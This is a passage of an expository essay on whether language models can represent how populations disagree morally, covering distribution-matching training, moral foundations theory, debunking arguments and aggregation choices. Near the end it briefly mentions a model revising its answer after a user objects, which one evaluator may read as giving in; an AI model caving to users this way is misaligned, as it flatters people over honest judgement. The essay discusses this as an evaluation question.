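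Commenters can read one another's replies, so their verdicts aren't independent. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which used dilemmas from the same forum, found that people's judgements respond to how divided a group is and which side seems more certain. Some of the apparent consensus on Reddit may come from commenters following earlier replies.

The researchers also kept only two verdicts, that the poster was in the wrong or was not. These verdicts cover 98.6% of comments but do not record how strongly anyone felt. In the example with the care-minded and purity-minded halves, such data would show the even split but not the scores of +.6 and −.4.

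### Does training on distributions generalize?

Prompting a model with sampled values leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) instead trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to opinion polls. The training minimized cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is:

*loss* = −*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*)

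*P* is the share of people who say yes, and *Q* is the probability the model assigns to yes. If 60% of people say yes, the loss is 0.67 when *Q* is .60 and 1.85 when *Q* is .99. The loss is lowest when *Q* matches the split among people, and much higher when the model is almost certain of the majority answer.

Jo measured the mismatch with Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Simply making all the model's answers less confident by the same factor reduced it to 0.17, so about half the improvement could come from correcting overconfidence, without any knowledge of what people think.

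Training on one topic nearly always improved answers on the others. Some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. But some versions of the model also got worse in unexpected ways. The one trained on polls did worse on a test of general knowledge. Another, trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but told jokes without punchlines.

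These results show that a model can learn a population's spread of opinion well enough to apply it to new questions from similar polls. They are weaker evidence about moral judgement, because the polls covered American public opinion rather than moral dilemmas, and Jo did not test whether the gains carry over to other countries. A model trained on how Americans disagree might wrongly predict that Moroccans disagree about the same things.

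### From what people value to what is right

Even a perfect model of this kind would only predict what people will say about an act. Psychologists disagree about how much the data can help answer the separate question of whether the act is right.

Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, urged liberal researchers to recognize loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns, "even if they are not *your* moral concerns". They said they were not asking for praise of group favouritism or unequal power. They described opponents of same-sex marriage as having sincere moral motives, but predicted that allowing it would strengthen marriage. Someone can count a concern as moral and still reject the conclusion people draw from it.

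A stronger view is that binding concerns deserve equal standing with care and fairness when we decide what to do. One argument is that most societies have built their moralities on all five foundations, and the liberal West is the exception. But this shows only that binding concerns are common, and most societies have also accepted practices, such as slavery, that almost nobody now defends.

A better argument is that people need structure to flourish. Institutions that have lasted for centuries probably meet some need, even if nobody can say which, so they deserve the benefit of the doubt. Haidt and Graham call such justifications "practical and ultimately utilitarian". If so, authority matters because of what it does for people, which is a reason to respect it where it helps but not to give it an independent standing equal to care's.

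The psychologist John Jost objects to moving from describing these concerns to endorsing them. In a review of *The Righteous Mind*, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012), he argues that what causes a belief is a separate question from whether it is valid. He also suggests that the liberal emphasis on impartiality, which Haidt sees as a narrowing of morality, may be a great cultural achievement.

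In *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020), Jost and three colleagues went further, accusing moral foundations theorists of merely asserting that binding concerns are genuinely moral. In surveys of 225 students and 249 online workers, people with a stronger desire for definite answers tended to score higher on the binding foundations, while more empathetic people scored higher on care and fairness. The researchers also cited studies linking binding concerns to prejudice and to blaming victims.

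Jost's distinction between causes and validity is sound, but it also limits what these surveys can show. If a belief's origin does not settle whether it is valid, then we cannot discredit respect for authority by tracing it to a desire for certainty, or vindicate care by tracing it to empathy. The motives also explained little of the variation among the online workers, only 8% in binding scores and 20% in individualizing scores. The links with prejudice are a more serious criticism because they concern how people treat others, but they count against loyalty only for someone who already gives moral weight to the people it excludes.

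### Can science discredit an intuition?

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene thinks science can help discredit some intuitions. In the 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene compares gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. Gut reactions help us cooperate within a group, but they are a poor guide when groups with different moralities conflict. Greene recommends slower reasoning about everyone's welfare for those conflicts, a form of utilitarianism.

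Greene's argument about particular intuitions has two premises. In the trolley problem, for example:

1. People's verdicts depend partly on whether the killer uses personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference.

If both premises are true, the verdicts are to that extent unreliable. Experiments in 45 countries support the first premise. The philosopher Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that the second is itself a moral judgement, and that the argument depends mostly on it. An experiment can show that people condemn an act because it disgusts them, but not that disgust is morally irrelevant. In a weighted-sum model, researchers can estimate the coefficient for purity, but they need a moral argument to conclude that it ought to be zero.

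Debunking arguments can also undermine the intuitions their proponents want to keep. If purity is suspect because it evolved to prevent disease, so may care be, because it evolved to protect children. To reject purity and keep care, Greene needs a reason to think welfare matters that doesn't depend on evolution.

### Three readings of an even split

Relativists, realists and pluralists can all accept that the population in the example is evenly split over training surgeons on corpses.

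On a relativist reading, the act is right by the standards of the care-minded half and wrong by those of the purity-minded half, and no further fact decides between them. Relativists often take a culture's standards as the relevant ones, but if 30% of Nation A disagrees with the majority, it is unclear why the majority's weights should define what is right for that minority. Relativists could appeal to each person's own standards instead, but then a society has no shared standard for settling disputes.

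On a realist reading, the act is either permissible or not, so one half is mistaken. The distribution doesn't show which half, just as a poll about the Earth's age wouldn't show how old it is. Realists also have to explain why the disagreement persists. Some of it may come from different beliefs about the facts, as with the Indian widow who eats fish, but differences that remain after people agree on the facts are harder to explain.

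Pluralists hold that care and purity are both real values, that neither reduces to the other, and that there may be more than one reasonable way to weigh them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reflects this view in noting that disagreement may show legitimate differences in moral outlook rather than error. A pluralist can respect both halves of the population and still reject the view of someone who gives care no weight. But the distribution does not show where the limits of reasonable weighing lie.

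Moral foundations theory is pluralist only about human psychology, in that it claims people have several distinct moral concerns. It could be true even if only one of those concerns tracked anything of real moral importance, and the existence of many real values would not make it true.

### Decisions that no survey can make

A designer who wants a system to use people's moral weights must first choose whose weights to use. Suppose Nation A has 10 million inhabitants and Nation B has 90 million. Approval of the act is 50% if each nation counts equally and 34% if each person does. The designer could also count only the system's users, or only the people the decision affects.

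Next, the designer needs a rule for combining weights. Suppose 45% of people are care-minded, with scores of +.6, and 55% are purity-minded, with scores of −.4. A majority vote goes against the act, but the average score is +.05, which favours it. Averaging assumes that one person's +.6 is comparable to another's −.4. In the example, everyone's two coefficients add up to 1, so each person has the same total influence. Letting the total vary would give more influence to people who take morality more seriously, or who merely choose higher ratings.

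*VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, an attempt to involve the public in this step. Participants explain their values in interviews assisted by a language model, and the process combines those values into a target that the participants endorse. This gives people more influence than a questionnaire does, but someone still has to choose the participants and decide what counts as endorsement.

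The designer must also decide whether some weights should count for less, or not at all. Including or excluding people who give no weight to outsiders is a moral choice. Judging a model's behaviour also involves moral choices. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that when a model revises its answer after a user objects, one evaluator may call the revision principled and another may call it giving in. A test that uses either evaluator's standard is therefore not neutral.

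The right output depends on what the user asks. A user who wants to know how their neighbours would react needs the distribution of judgements, while one who asks what they should do needs advice. A system that drew its verdict at random from the population could give two people in the same situation opposite advice.

Russo and colleagues tried an Overton version of their method, which combines several value profiles into one answer. In a test, 100 people rated these answers as reflecting more perspectives, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant, but with about 500 comparisons, such a small margin could easily be chance. Even a strong preference would not show that the answers help people act well.
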